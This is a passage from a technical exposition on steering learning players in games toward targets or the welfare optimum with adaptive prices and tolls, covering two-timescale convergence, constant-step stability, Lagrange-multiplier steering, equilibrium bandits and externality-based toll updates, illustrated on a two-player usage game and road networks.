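The square bracket is the equilibrium noise, and the argument on the players' clock has already established that it vanishes. The random errors N die away because of the condition on the squares. What remains is a small-step version of the slow equation,

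da/dt = g(x\*(a), a).

This is the differential equation the signal would follow if the players were always at equilibrium. If its solutions approach a particular signal a°, the controller's signal converges to a° and the players converge to x\*(a°).

In the usage game the equilibrium total at price a is 10 − a/2, so the slow equation is

da/dt = (10 − a/2) − 8 = (4 − a)/2.

The price moves toward 4 at a rate proportional to its distance from 4. Starting at zero, it follows a(t) = 4 − 4·exp(−t/2).

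The players' learning rule no longer appears in this slow equation, so any rule that reaches the same equilibria would produce the same equation. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore rely on existing results on learning in games for the players' convergence at a fixed price, and analyse only the slow equation.

### What convergence requires

For every value of the signal, the game must have exactly one equilibrium, and that equilibrium must move smoothly and at most in proportion to changes in the signal. If there were several equilibria, x\*(a) would not describe a definite outcome. In the earlier game, for example, a price of 13 allowed more than one equilibrium, so a controller could not tell from the price where usage would end up. If the equilibrium could jump, a tiny change in price might leave the players far from it again when they had almost reached it.

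Strong monotonicity provides both properties. Suppose that prices a and b, each a list with one entry per player, lead to equilibria x and y away from the edge of the allowed range. Then F(x) = a and F(y) = b, and the defining inequality becomes ⟨y − x, b − a⟩ ≤ −μ‖y − x‖². The left-hand side is at least −‖y − x‖·‖b − a‖, so ‖y − x‖ ≤ ‖b − a‖/μ. In the usage game μ is 2, so the equilibrium moves at most half as far as the prices do. Chandak and colleagues prove a similar bound that also covers equilibria at the edge.

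The players' learning rule must reach the equilibrium from any starting point under every fixed signal, not only the final one, because the signal passes through many values on its way there. Players who circle the equilibrium forever don't meet this condition, and slowing the controller down would not help, because they never settle however long the signal stays fixed. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, best-response learning meets the condition in zero-sum games and potential games, and gradient-based rules meet it in various games with continuous actions.

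The target signal must be a stable point of the slow equation, so that solutions starting nearby stay nearby and approach it. This condition rules out controllers that correct in the wrong direction. Suppose the controller sets a separate price for each player but swaps their measurements, so it raises player 1's price when player 2 uses more than 4 units, and raises player 2's price when player 1 does. Prices of 4 and 4 are still a resting point. But if the prices differ by D, the player with the higher price uses D/2 fewer units than the other at equilibrium, and the controller responds by charging that player even more. The slow equation for the difference is dD/dt = D/2, so any initial difference grows exponentially. Slowing the controller down doesn't fix this, because the fault remains even when the players are exactly at equilibrium.

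Finally, the actions and the signal must stay bounded. The argument on the players' timescale treats (e_k/η_k)·g as negligible, but if g grows without limit, this term may not shrink even though e_k/η_k does. The signal can also become unbounded when the actions are bounded, if the target is unreachable. Suppose each of two players can use at most 3 units and the target total is 8. Usage then falls short by at least 2 in every round, so the controller lowers the price each time. Because its steps have an infinite sum, the price falls without limit.

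Chandak and colleagues rule this out by assuming that some set of actions strictly inside the players' limits meets the target. They prove that the signal's expected squared distance from a correct value stays bounded. In the scheme of Maheshwari and colleagues, bounded actions are enough to keep prices bounded, because each new price is a weighted average of the old price and a quantity computed from current play. When actions are unbounded, a different proof of boundedness is needed. *A stability criterion for two timescale stochastic approximation schemes* gave the first sufficient conditions for boundedness, extending an earlier criterion for procedures with a single step size.

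Maheshwari and colleagues call convergence global if the process reaches the target from any starting actions and any starting signal, with any step sizes that satisfy the conditions. Local convergence requires the signal to start near its target and the players to start near the equilibrium for that signal. The step sizes and their ratio must also be small from the first round, because the usual conditions restrict them only in the long run. Otherwise, a few large early steps could carry the signal out of the region from which the slow equation leads back to the target.

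A standard way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every solution until the solution reaches the target. In the usage game, (a − 4)² decreases from any starting price, so the slow equation is globally stable. Maheshwari and colleagues prove global convergence for games in which each player's cost depends on a weighted sum of its neighbours' actions, under certain conditions on the weights. They prove local convergence for road tolls.

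### Constant steps in the usage game

Shrinking steps remove the effect of noise in the long run but make the controller slow to respond to change. Suppose the right price in the usage game changes in round 10,000. With a step of k^(−0.9), the slow equation implies that the controller needs about 7,100 more rounds to halve its error. Constant steps keep the controller responsive and make it possible to calculate exactly how fast it can adapt.

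Keep the players' step at 0.1 and let the controller's step be a constant e. Adding the two players' updates gives

total ← total + 0.1·(40 − 4·total − 2a).

The difference between the players shrinks by a fifth in every round whatever the price, so only the total matters. Let S be the total minus 8 and A the price minus 4. The two updates become

S ← 0.6S − 0.2A

A ← A + eS.

To find how the errors evolve, look for patterns in which one round multiplies both S and A by the same number λ. Substituting λS and λA on the left gives λ² − 1.6λ + 0.6 + 0.2e = 0, so

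λ = 0.8 ± √(0.04 − 0.2e).

If e is below 0.2, both solutions are real numbers between 0.6 and 1, and the errors shrink smoothly. Above 0.2, the number under the root is negative, so λ is complex and the errors oscillate. Their size changes by an overall factor of √(0.6 + 0.2e) per round, which is less than 1 if e is below 2. The oscillations therefore shrink when e is between 0.2 and 2 and grow when e is above 2. Actual usage cannot fall below zero, which would limit the oscillations, but the price would still not settle.

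Starting from the selfish equilibrium, different values of e lead to the following results:

| Controller's step e | Behaviour | Rounds until the price stays within 0.04 of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | smooth approach | 447 |
| 0.2 | smooth approach, at the limit | 28 |
| 1 | shrinking oscillation | 41 |
| 2 | oscillation of constant size | never |
| 2.5 | growing oscillation | never |

The slow equation predicts that the price error shrinks by a fraction e/2 per round. At e = 0.02, the prediction is 1% and the true long-run figure is 1.03%. At e = 0.2, the prediction is 10% and the true figure approaches 20%. The slow equation describes the path poorly at that speed, but the price still reaches 4, faster than predicted. A very slow controller is safe but takes sixteen times as many rounds.

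At e = 0.2 the approach is still smooth, even though the controller's step is twice the players' step. The two steps are not directly comparable, because the controller's converts excess usage into a price and the players' converts a slope into usage. A fairer comparison is the fraction of its own error that each side removes per round. The players remove two fifths, and the controller would remove e/2 if the players were always at equilibrium, which is one tenth at e = 0.2. In this game the approach is smooth as long as the controller's fraction is at most a quarter of the players'. Borkar's condition does not depend on the units, because a ratio that tends to zero does so in any units.

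### Controllers that keep pace with the players

At e = 1, the controller would remove half of its error per round, more than the players' two fifths, and the price still converges. A large separation between the two speeds is therefore sufficient for steering but not necessary, and some schemes are designed to work without it.

Shakarami, Cherukuri and Monshizadeh (2022), in *Dynamic interventions with limited knowledge in network games*, consider players with quadratic payoffs who affect their neighbours in a network. The players follow their gradients in continuous time. The regulator knows the target x° but not the payoffs, and it raises a player's price while that player is above its target and lowers it while the player is below. In the notation used here,

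dx/dt = F(x) − a, da/dt = x − x°.

Neither equation contains a small factor to slow the regulator down. Shakarami and colleagues prove that play nevertheless converges to the target from any starting actions. The proof tracks a single quantity, the combined squared error in actions and prices:

V = ½‖x − x°‖² + ½‖a − a°‖²,

where a° is the price that makes x° the equilibrium. If the target is away from the edge of the allowed range, F(x°) = a°, and the rate of change of V is

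⟨x − x°, F(x) − F(x°)⟩ − ⟨x − x°, a − a°⟩ + ⟨a − a°, x − x°⟩.

The last two terms cancel. A wrong price pushes the actions away from the target, but the resulting error in the actions corrects the price at the same rate. Strong monotonicity makes the remaining term at most −μ‖x − x°‖², so V falls whenever the actions are off target. The price may overshoot, but it cannot oscillate forever.

A similar argument works in the usage game with one price and any speed e if we divide the price term in V by e. The limit of e = 2 thus comes from the discrete rounds, in which both sides act on information one step old.

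The proof by Shakarami and colleagues also holds when actions and prices are limited, provided some permitted price makes the target an equilibrium. They simulated ten competing firms with partly interchangeable products and a regulator that could tax each unit by at most 2. The firms' outputs converged to the optimum, in which two firms produce nothing.

If the regulator instead knows how strongly each player affects the others, it can react even faster by setting each price directly from current play, as in Sandholm's variable tolls, with no gradual adjustment. Shakarami and colleagues prove that this also converges from any start, though when the regulator's prices are limited, their proof requires that the players influence each other only weakly.

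*Adaptive Incentive Design* (Ratliff and Fiez, 2018) takes a different approach. The planner has a target but does not know the players' preferences. It knows that each player's update rule is a weighted sum of known functions, but it does not know the weights. In every round, the planner chooses incentives that would bring the players to the target in the next round if its estimates of the weights were right, observes what the players do, and corrects the estimates with a constant step size.

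In the usage game, the update rule of a player with step size 0.1 is

next xᵢ = θ + 0.7xᵢ − 0.1xⱼ − 0.1a, with θ = 2.

Suppose the planner knows everything here except θ, which it takes to be 1.5. Both players are at 5 units, and the planner wants them at 4. It predicts that a price of 5 will achieve this, but they land on 4.5. The miss of 0.5 equals the planner's error in θ. If the planner halves this error each round, the next two misses are 0.25 and 0.125, and the price falls toward 4.

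The players are out of equilibrium throughout, but the equilibrium noise that caused errors in the first controller does not affect the planner, because it compares their next move with its own prediction of that move. Ratliff and Fiez prove that under such a scheme the responses of these myopic players converge to the target, provided the planner's constant step is small enough (below 2 in this example) and play varies enough to reveal all the weights. Vasileiou and colleagues later relaxed the requirement of varied play considerably. Ratliff and Fiez also report simulations in which their planner reached the target without knowing how the players made their decisions, though their theorems do not cover that case.

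## Can a controller steer when it sees only the distance to its target?

A controller can steer players' combined actions to a target even if it sees only the current distance to it. In the usage game, the controller raised the price whenever total usage exceeded 8 and lowered it whenever usage fell below 8. Chandak and colleagues prove that the same rule works in any strongly monotone game, even with many players, several targets at once and noisy learning. The targets must be linear in the players' actions, and the players must be able to meet them without pushing their actions to the limits of what is allowed.

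### The algorithm

Each player chooses a list of quantities, such as its electricity use in every hour of a day, from a bounded and convex set. Convex means that the average of any two permitted actions is also permitted. If x lists the quantities of all the players, the controller's targets are

Ax = ℓ.

Here ℓ lists the target values, and A is a table of weights with one row per target. In the usage game, A is the single row (1, 1) and ℓ is 8. The weights matter when a unit from one player burdens the system more than a unit from another. For example, the interference an access point measures in a wireless network is the sum of the devices' transmission powers, each weighted by the strength of its channel.

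The control signal a contains one number per target. Round k has three steps:

1. The controller broadcasts a.
2. Each player takes a gradient step, xᵢ ← Πᵢ(xᵢ + η_k·(gᵢ − (Aᵀa)ᵢ)). Here gᵢ is the player's noisy estimate of the slope of its own reward, and Πᵢ moves the result to the nearest permitted action if the step has left the permitted set.
3. The controller adds a multiple of the violation it measured at the start of the round, a ← a + e_k·(Ax − ℓ).

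The term (Aᵀa)ᵢ is the price that player i faces. It is the sum of the numbers in the signal, each multiplied by the weight of the player's action in the corresponding target. Suppose that a unit from player 2 loads the facility twice as much as one from player 1, and that the target is x₁ + 2x₂ = 12. Player 1 then pays a per unit and player 2 pays 2a. The signal settles at about 2.18, where player 1 uses 4.73 units and player 2 uses 3.64. The controller guarantees only that the players meet the target. Using 4 units each would also have met it, and welfare would have been 80 instead of 79.5.

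The signal can be much shorter than the list of prices. With 1,000 households and 24 hours, there are 24,000 prices, but the controller measures 24 totals and broadcasts 24 numbers. It does not need to know the households' rewards or consumption limits, and it never measures any single household's use. The regulator of Shakarami and colleagues applied the same correction, but with a separate target and price for every player.

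### The signal as a Lagrange multiplier

A Lagrange multiplier is a price on a constraint. To maximise a function H(x) subject to Ax = ℓ, one looks for an x and a list of multipliers a such that

∇H(x) = Aᵀa and Ax = ℓ.

At such a point, any small change in x that would raise H raises ⟨a, Ax − ℓ⟩ by the same amount. A standard method finds this point by moving x uphill on H(x) − ⟨a, Ax − ℓ⟩ while adding a multiple of Ax − ℓ to a. Replacing ∇H(x) with F(x), the list of slopes of the players' own rewards, gives the algorithm above. The method can work even if the players are not maximising a common function.

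In a game, the constrained problem is to find a generalised Nash equilibrium, a profile in which no player can gain by changing its own action while still satisfying the shared constraint. This definition alone admits too many profiles. If total usage in the usage game must be exactly 8, neither player can change its usage alone, so every split of the 8 units qualifies. But the controller broadcasts one number and both players have the same weight, so they face the same price, and only the even split is consistent with equal prices. At 5 and 3 units, for example, player 1 would keep its usage at a price of 2, while player 2 would need a price of 6.

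Chandak and colleagues show that a suitable signal exists by considering the game without prices, but with joint actions restricted to those that meet the targets. Rosen's 1965 theorem ensures that this game has an equilibrium where the same multipliers for the shared constraint apply to every player. These multipliers, with their sign adjusted to fit the prices, are the signal the controller needs.

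The argument requires Slater's condition, which here means that some profile meets the targets while staying strictly inside every player's limits. In the usage game with a target of 8, a limit of 4.5 units per player satisfies the condition, because both players can use 4 units. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. If the limit is exactly 4 units, no profile strictly inside the limits adds up to 8, yet both players still use 4 units at any price up to 4.

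### Why the price settles

The proof starts from how the equilibrium responds to the signal. Let x be the equilibrium for signal a and y the equilibrium for signal b. No permitted move away from x can raise a player's reward to first order, even if x is at the edge of the permitted set, so

⟨y − x, F(x) − Aᵀa⟩ ≤ 0.

The same holds with the two equilibria exchanged. Adding the two inequalities and applying strong monotonicity gives

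⟨Ay − Ax, b − a⟩ ≤ −μ‖y − x‖².

With a single target, this means the load Ax never rises when the price rises. The inequality also bounds how far the equilibrium moves, as the two-timescale argument requires: ‖y − x‖ ≤ (‖A‖/μ)·‖b − a‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a list of actions.

If the players were always at equilibrium, the controller would repeatedly take small steps toward the value of the map

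g(a) = a + γ(Ax\*(a) − ℓ),

where γ is the smaller of μ/‖A‖² and 1. The constant γ appears only in the proof, so the controller need not know it. A signal that g leaves unchanged is one at which the players meet the targets. Expanding the square and using the inequality above gives

‖g(b) − g(a)‖² ≤ ‖b − a‖² − (2μγ − γ²‖A‖²)·‖y − x‖².

The choice of γ makes the bracket positive, so the map is non-expansive, meaning it never moves two signals further apart. It is a contraction if it always shrinks distances by at least a fixed factor.

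In the usage game, μ and ‖A‖² are both 2, so γ is 1. The equilibrium total at price a is 10 − a/2, and the map is

g(a) = a + (10 − a/2) − 8 = a/2 + 2.

This is a contraction, because it halves the distance between any two prices, and its only fixed point is 4.

Now suppose that each player can use at most 4.5 units. At any price below 2, both players want more than that, so they stay at the limit and total usage is 9. In this range the map is now g(a) = a + 1, which sends prices of 0 and 1 to 1 and 2, leaving them just as far apart. The price still rises because usage is above the target, but the controller gets no sign that it is getting closer.

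Limits can also allow more than one correct price. Suppose an empty facility is worth only 8 per unit to player 2, player 1 can use at most 5 units, and the target total is 5. At every price from 3 to 5, player 1 uses 5 units and player 2 uses none. Chandak and colleagues therefore prove that, with probability 1, the signal approaches the set of correct signals and Ax approaches ℓ. The outcome is still unique. Any two correct signals produce the same load, so the left-hand side of ⟨Ay − Ax, b − a⟩ ≤ −μ‖y − x‖² is zero and x = y.

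### How fast the violation shrinks

With a contraction, each round removes a share of the remaining error proportional to the controller's step. Without one, the proof shows only that in round k the squared distance from the signal to a correct value falls by roughly the controller's step, e_k, times the squared violation at equilibrium, apart from errors with a finite sum. The squared distance cannot fall below zero, so the sum of these reductions is finite too. The violation at equilibrium also cannot rise by much from one round to the next. After k rounds, its square is therefore at most a constant divided by the sum of the controller's steps, which is at least k·e_k.

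The players' lag behind the equilibrium adds a second term, and the result is a bound on the expected squared violation:

E‖Ax − ℓ‖² ≤ C·(η_k + 1/(k·e_k)).

Larger controller steps reduce the second term, but the step-size conditions limit how large they can be. If the players' steps are k^(−p) and the controller's are k^(−q), the proof requires p > 0.5 and 2q > 3p, so q must exceed 0.75. The bound can then fall almost as fast as k^(−1/4). At that rate, halving the mean squared violation takes 16 times as many rounds.

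The guarantee is much better without action limits. Chandak (2025), in *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, proves that the mean squared error of coupled updates falls at a rate of 1/k when both the fast and the slow map are contractions. Halving the error then takes twice as many rounds. For the steering algorithm, the slow map is a contraction if actions are unlimited and no target is a combination of the others. But the 1/k rate requires both step sizes to be proportional to 1/k, with constants that depend on the game, which the controller does not know. If the controller's steps shrink faster than the players', the step sizes can be chosen without that knowledge, and the rate is k^(−c) for any c below 1.

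A companion paper, *Non-Expansive Mappings in Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Chandak, 2025), isolates the effect of the limits by comparing the multiplier method with and without limits on the variables in a 20-variable optimisation problem. Averaged over 200 runs, the method converged faster without them. In all three kinds of problem the paper tested, convergence was fastest with step sizes that violate the theorem's conditions, which suggests that the proven rate is pessimistic. With those step sizes, however, raising the scale of the fast steps from 0.1 to 0.5 made some runs diverge beyond 10^200.

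In the capped usage game, the slow rate would not last. According to the slow equation, the price takes 2 units of time to climb from 0 to 2, compared with 1.39 without the cap. Once the price reaches 2, the map is a contraction again. The k^(−1/4) guarantee has to cover games in which the map never becomes a contraction. Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Non-Expansive Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, show that in the worst case no schedule of slow steps fixed in advance can improve the part of the bound that comes from the sum of the steps. They reach a rate close to T^(−1/3), where T is the total number of samples, by changing the algorithm to add a small pull that makes the slow map a contraction and to correct the bias in the feedback that the slow update receives.

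### Simulations

Chandak and colleagues simulated 1,000 households that spread their electricity use over 24 hours. Each household had hourly and daily limits, valued electricity differently at different hours, and received less reward as total consumption in an hour rose. The controller had a target for each hour, chosen to flatten the daily peak. Over 100 runs with noisy slope estimates, consumption converged to the targets. Without a controller, the households overused some hours and underused others.

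The second experiment had 100 players with five quantities each and a controller whose goal was to minimise a quadratic cost, xᵀGx + ρᵀx. The slope of this cost is 2Gx + ρ, which is zero when 2Gx = −ρ, so the controller can use A = 2G and ℓ = −ρ. With steering, the cost converged to its minimum. It also converged when the players followed the slope of the controller's cost instead, but the sum of their own rewards was then much lower. Steering can produce higher rewards because G was built so that many profiles have the same cost, and players who still follow their own rewards settle on one that is better for them.

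Two further experiments tested cases the theorems don't cover. In the first, the hourly targets changed over time, either smoothly or in jumps, and consumption followed them. In the second, no permitted profile could meet the targets of the quadratic problem. Keeping the signal inside a sphere stopped it from growing without limit, and play settled at a lower cost than without control.

### Limits of the guarantee

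A quadratic objective qualifies only if its optimum lies inside the players' limits. Welfare in the usage game is quadratic, and its slopes are zero when 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 20 and 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 20. A controller with these two targets would steer the players to 4 units each. But suppose each player can use at most 3 units. The best permitted outcome is then 3 units each, where welfare is still rising in both players' usage and the controller sees a shortfall of 5 on both targets. As with any unreachable target, the signal grows without limit, in this case as a subsidy for usage that the players would have chosen without it.

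The same example weakens the claim to privacy, because the controller can combine two measurements with the known weights to calculate exactly how much each player uses. The signal is also no shorter than the list of prices. Privacy and a shorter signal are advantages of targets such as total loads, where a few numbers summarise many players.

The controller may be able to measure Ax without knowing the weights, as an access point measures interference, but each player needs its own weights to turn the signal into a price. A player may already know its weights, such as the size of the jobs it sends to a server, or the controller may have to send them. Usage can still reach the target when the weights are wrong. For example, if both players pay the same price although player 2's units count double, each uses 4 units and usage still reaches the target of 12. But wrong weights can also make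 prices diverge. This happened in the previous section when the controller swapped its two measurements, in effect using one table of weights to measure and another to set prices.

The theorems also require the players' slope estimates to be right on average. Players who see only their payoffs usually cannot meet this requirement, because they have to estimate the slope by comparing the payoffs of nearby actions, which slightly biases the estimate. Other learning rules can still bring such players to equilibrium. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (Dong, Wang and Yu, 2025) gives an algorithm that converges from payoffs alone at a rate of T^(−1/4), and faster if the game is strongly monotone. The paper also extends the analysis to games that change over time.

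A constant error in the slopes would do little harm in the usage game. If player 1 always overestimates its slope by 0.4, the price settles at 4.2 and the players use 4.1 and 3.9 units. The split is not the intended one, but the controller still reaches its target of 8 because it reacts to the players' usage regardless of the reasons for it. The theorems assume that players do not try to influence the signal, for example by deliberately distorting their slopes, though Chandak and colleagues conjecture that even a large group could not gain by doing so.

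A more basic restriction is that the target is a set of equations, so it cannot express a goal such as keeping usage below 8. If the players used 6 units on their own, the algorithm would subsidise them until they used 8. Most welfare functions are also not quadratic, and Chandak and colleagues describe optimising performance at equilibrium as intractable in general. Even in the usage game, someone has to give the algorithm the target of 8.

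### Choosing among a few settings

Some controllers cannot adjust a price gradually and must pick one of a few policies. *Learning to Control Unknown Multi-Agent Systems* (Chandak) mentions odd-even rules, under which cars with odd and even number plates may drive on alternate days. *Equilibrium Bandits* (Chandak, Bistritz and Bambos, 2023) studies this version of the problem. The controller observes a noisy measurement of its own objective, such as social welfare, and tries to find the policy with the best equilibrium rather than reach a given target.

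The name refers to multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. The complication here is that the reward of an option drifts as the players adjust to it. Suppose that both players in the usage game use 5 units and the controller switches to a price of either 4 or 8:

| Rounds since the switch | Welfare at a price of 4 | Welfare at a price of 8 |
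|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.2 | 79.8 |
| 2 | 79.4 | 79.6 |
| 3 | 79.8 | 78.4 |
| 10 | 80.0 | 75.1 |

For the first two rounds the wrong price looks better, because usage passes close to the optimum as it falls to 3 units each. A standard bandit algorithm treats each observation as a fair sample of the option's value, so it can keep making such mistakes forever. Trying every policy for a fixed period works only if the period is long enough, and the controller cannot determine the required length without knowing how close the policies are in value.

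UECB, the algorithm of Chandak and colleagues, assumes that under any fixed policy the players' distance from equilibrium is multiplied by at most exp(−1/τ) each round. After m rounds of the same policy, the objective at equilibrium therefore differs from its current value by at most L·exp(−m/τ), where L reflects how strongly the objective depends on the players' actions. For each policy, the controller adds this margin to the current value to get an upper bound on the objective at equilibrium, and it picks the policy with the highest bound.

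The controller keeps the chosen policy for a whole block of rounds. A policy's block length grows exponentially with each return to that policy, so play has time to settle under promising policies, while poor ones take up few rounds. If the measurements are noisy, the controller averages them over the second half of the latest block, because play in the first half is too far from equilibrium. It also adds a second margin for the remaining noise.

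Here, regret is the controller's total shortfall against always having the best policy's equilibrium. Over T rounds, and for fixed gaps between the policies, UECB keeps expected regret on the order of

log T + τ·log τ + τ·log log T.

The first term comes from noisy observations, as usual, and the other two come from waiting. Some waiting is unavoidable because two policies can produce identical results until the players have nearly settled. A lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, except by factors logarithmic in τ.

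In a strongly monotone game where the players take gradient steps of constant size η, each round multiplies the distance to equilibrium by at most √(1 − 2μη + η²B²), where B bounds how fast the slopes F can change. In the usage game, μ is 2, B is 4 and η is 0.1, so the factor is 0.87 and τ is about 7.3. The true value of τ is 4.5, so a controller that uses the bound waits somewhat longer than necessary.

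Chandak and colleagues tested UECB on a simulated electricity market with 1,000 players and 10 resources, in which each policy determined which resources each player could use. UECB's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, while the regret of standard bandit algorithms grew in proportion to the number of rounds. In this test the controller could also see the players' current actions, which the general method does not require.

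UECB needs a bound on τ in advance, and its guarantee assumes that the players' updates are noise-free. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, by Choi, Sattar and colleagues, instead estimates how a hidden state responds to the controller. It assumes that the state follows unknown linear equations. In the usage game, usage follows linear equations under gradient play when nobody is at a limit. The method first chooses actions at random to learn how they affect later rewards, then commits to a planned sequence of actions.

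## How can a controller find the welfare optimum when it has no target to aim at?

A controller can find the welfare optimum without a target if it can measure how the players' current actions affect each other or affect welfare. Each round, it moves the price in a direction that raises welfare at equilibrium. In the usage game, such a controller would reach the price of 4 without being given the target total usage of 8.

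The controller could instead learn the players' rewards first and compute the optimum from them. The no-regret scheme of Vasileiou and colleagues does this, and its estimation error falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. Rules that adjust the price directly are simpler, but they differ in what the controller must know, and some can leave the price stuck far from the optimum.

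### Following the slope of equilibrium welfare

The most direct method is to work out how welfare at equilibrium changes with the price and to move the price uphill. When both players in the usage game pay the same price a, each uses 5 − a/4 units, and equilibrium welfare is

W(x\*(a)) = 75 + 2.5a − 0.3125a².

The slope is 2.5 − 0.625a, which is positive below a price of 4 and negative above it. A controller that follows this slope in small steps therefore reaches 4 from either side.

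This slope is the hypergradient. The price affects welfare only through the players' responses, so by the chain rule the hypergradient is

[dx\*/da]ᵀ∇W(x\*(a)).

Here ∇W lists the slopes of welfare in the players' actions, and dx\*/da is a table of equilibrium sensitivities, which give the response of each player's equilibrium action to each player's price. At an equilibrium away from the edge of the allowed range, F(x\*(a)) = a. If a price changes slightly, both sides must change by the same amount, which gives

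dx\*/da = DF⁻¹.

DF is the game Jacobian, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the change in player i's own slope when player j adds a unit. *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general formula for signals that enter the rewards in other ways.

In the usage game, DF has −3 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Raising player 1's price by 1 therefore lowers player 1's usage by 3/8 and raises player 2's by 1/8. The controller can calculate these responses only if it knows the entries of DF, which are second derivatives of the players' rewards. With 1,000 players, DF has a million entries.

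Another difficulty is that the formula applies only at equilibrium, so older methods let the players settle before every change in the signal. Liu and colleagues instead evaluate the formula at the players' current actions, and the players and the controller each take one step per round. If both stop changing, the players are at equilibrium and the formula is exact.

With controller steps proportional to 1/k and player steps proportional to k^(−2/3), the mean squared errors of both the signal and the actions fall as k^(−2/3), so halving the errors takes about 2.8 times as many rounds. For players who choose probabilities, the proven rate is k^(−2/7), so halving the errors takes about 11 times as many rounds. For these players, the method also mixes a small, shrinking share of uniformly random choice into each strategy, because the updates can break down when probabilities get close to zero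 too early. In a test with tolls on 20 links of the Sioux Falls road network, the method failed after a few rounds without this mixing.

Updating the control signal and the agents' strategies at the same time saves a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues simulated an emission tax on 100 competing firms and compared their method with two that solved for equilibrium before every update. Their method needed more updates (813, compared with 626 and 519) but finished in 2.1 seconds, while the others took 11.3 and 71.6.

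A controller that cannot calculate the hypergradient can estimate it by experiment. In *Follower Agnostic Learning in Stackelberg Games* (Maheshwari, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), the controller tries two signals in each round, its current one and a copy shifted slightly in a random direction. The players take a fixed number of learning steps under each signal, and the controller compares the resulting welfare. In the usage game, welfare settles at 75 with a price of 0 and at about 75.25 with a price of 0.1, which suggests a slope of about 2.5. The controller needs no information about the rewards beyond the welfare it measures. If the players take enough steps in each round, the smallest expected squared hypergradient over T rounds is at most of order d/√T, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of prices.

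However, the hypergradient can also be zero at points that are not optimal. The convergence rates of Liu and colleagues rely on the assumption that equilibrium welfare is strongly concave in the signal, so that it has a single peak and no flat stretches. Without this assumption, they expect their method to find only a local optimum. Even the usage game violates it at prices above 20, where neither player uses the facility, welfare is zero, and a small change in the price has no effect.

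### Tolls that no longer affect traffic

Maheshwari and colleagues construct a road network in which nearly all the points with a zero hypergradient are bad. One unit of traffic chooses between two links, and the delay on each link equals its flow. If the tolls are a₁ and a₂, drivers switch until delay plus toll is the same on both links, so the flow on the first is

x₁ = (1 − a₁ + a₂)/2,

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Total travel time is then x₁² + x₂² = (1 + (a₁ − a₂)²)/2. It is lowest when the tolls are equal, at 0.5.

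Once the tolls differ by more than 1, all the traffic takes the link with the lower toll and total travel time is 1. A small change in either toll changes nobody's route, so the hypergradient is zero. A controller that starts with tolls of 3 and 0 never changes them, although travel takes twice as long as necessary. Testing nearby tolls does not help, because they produce the same traffic.

Starting without tolls avoids the trap in this network, because untolled drivers already split evenly, but in other networks the controller can get stuck at zero tolls. Suppose one road always takes 1.25 hours and the other takes u hours when a fraction u of the drivers use it. Without tolls, everyone takes the second road and spends an hour on it. A toll worth less than a quarter of an hour changes nobody's choice, so the hypergradient is zero from the start. The controller therefore never reaches the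 best split, which puts 62.5% of drivers on the second road and cuts the average trip to about 52 minutes.

In their toll experiment, Liu and colleagues assume that drivers sometimes take a more expensive route, so every route keeps some traffic. The hypergradient is then never exactly zero, but it can be too small to be useful. If drivers in the two-link network choose with a little of this randomness (a strength of 0.1 in the model), the slope is about 0.001 when the tolls differ by 2. Without randomness, the slope is 0.5 when the tolls differ by 0.5.

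### Moving each price toward the current externality

Maheshwari and colleagues avoid flat regions by using the harm that players currently do, rather than the effect of a price change. In each round, their controller moves every price part of the way toward the player's externality:

aᵢ ← (1 − β)aᵢ + β·eᵢ(x), where eᵢ(x) = ∂rᵢ/∂xᵢ − ∂W/∂xᵢ.

If welfare is the sum of the rewards, eᵢ is the externality price derived earlier, but evaluated at current play, so the controller doesn't need to know the optimum. Sandholm's variable tolls always equal the current externality, whereas the controller here moves toward it with a small step size β that shrinks faster than the players' step sizes.

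In the usage game, the controller moves player 1's price toward player 2's usage, and vice versa. With equal prices, the slow equation is

da/dt = (5 − a/4) − a = 5 − 1.25a.

The right-hand side is zero at 4. From a start at zero, the price follows 4 − 4·exp(−1.25t).

The faulty controller that swapped its measurements also tied each player's price to the other's usage, and any difference D between the two prices grew at a rate of D/2. The same effect occurs here, but each price also falls in proportion to its own size, which shrinks the difference at a rate of D. Together these give dD/dt = D/2 − D = −D/2, so the two prices converge.

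Prices can rest only where each one equals the externality at the equilibrium it produces. At such a point,

∂rᵢ/∂xᵢ − aᵢ = ∂W/∂xᵢ for every player.

Each player therefore follows the slope of welfare. Since no player can gain by changing its action, no small permitted change in the actions can raise welfare to first order. If welfare is strictly concave, the players are at its unique maximum. The argument also works when the optimum is at the edge of the allowed range. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that exactly one such resting point exists if actions are bounded and each set of prices has exactly one equilibrium, which shifts at most in proportion to any change in the prices.

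On each of the two links, an extra driver slows the others by an amount equal to the link's flow, so each toll moves toward the flow on its link. From tolls of 3 and 0, the first toll falls because its link is empty, and the second rises because its link is full. After about 0.69 units of time on the controller's clock, the tolls reach 1.5 and 0.5, and drivers start to return to the first link. Both tolls then settle at 0.5, the only resting point. In the network where the trap was at zero, the toll on the second road settles at 0.625 hours, which produces the best split.

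When welfare is not concave, a resting point can be a saddle, such as the one at prices of 5.7 each in the earlier example where the players interfere with each other twice as much. That saddle is unstable. If one player's price is slightly lower, that player uses more and the other's price rises, until the first player uses 6.67 units and the other uses none. This allocation is the true optimum, although the theorem does not cover this case.

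### When the externality update converges

An optimal resting point helps only if prices reach it. With a slow controller, this depends on the equation

da/dt = e(x\*(a)) − a,

together with the general conditions on step sizes, bounded play and the players' learning.

Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence from any start in a class of quadratic network games. Player i has the cost

½qᵢxᵢ² + αxᵢ·Σⱼwᵢⱼxⱼ,

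where wᵢⱼ is the strength of player j's influence on it. Let M be the table with the numbers qᵢ on the diagonal and αwᵢⱼ elsewhere. With prices a, the equilibrium is x\*(a) = −M⁻¹a. The social cost is ½Σ(xᵢ − ζᵢ)², so the controller wants each player at ζᵢ, and the slow equation simplifies to

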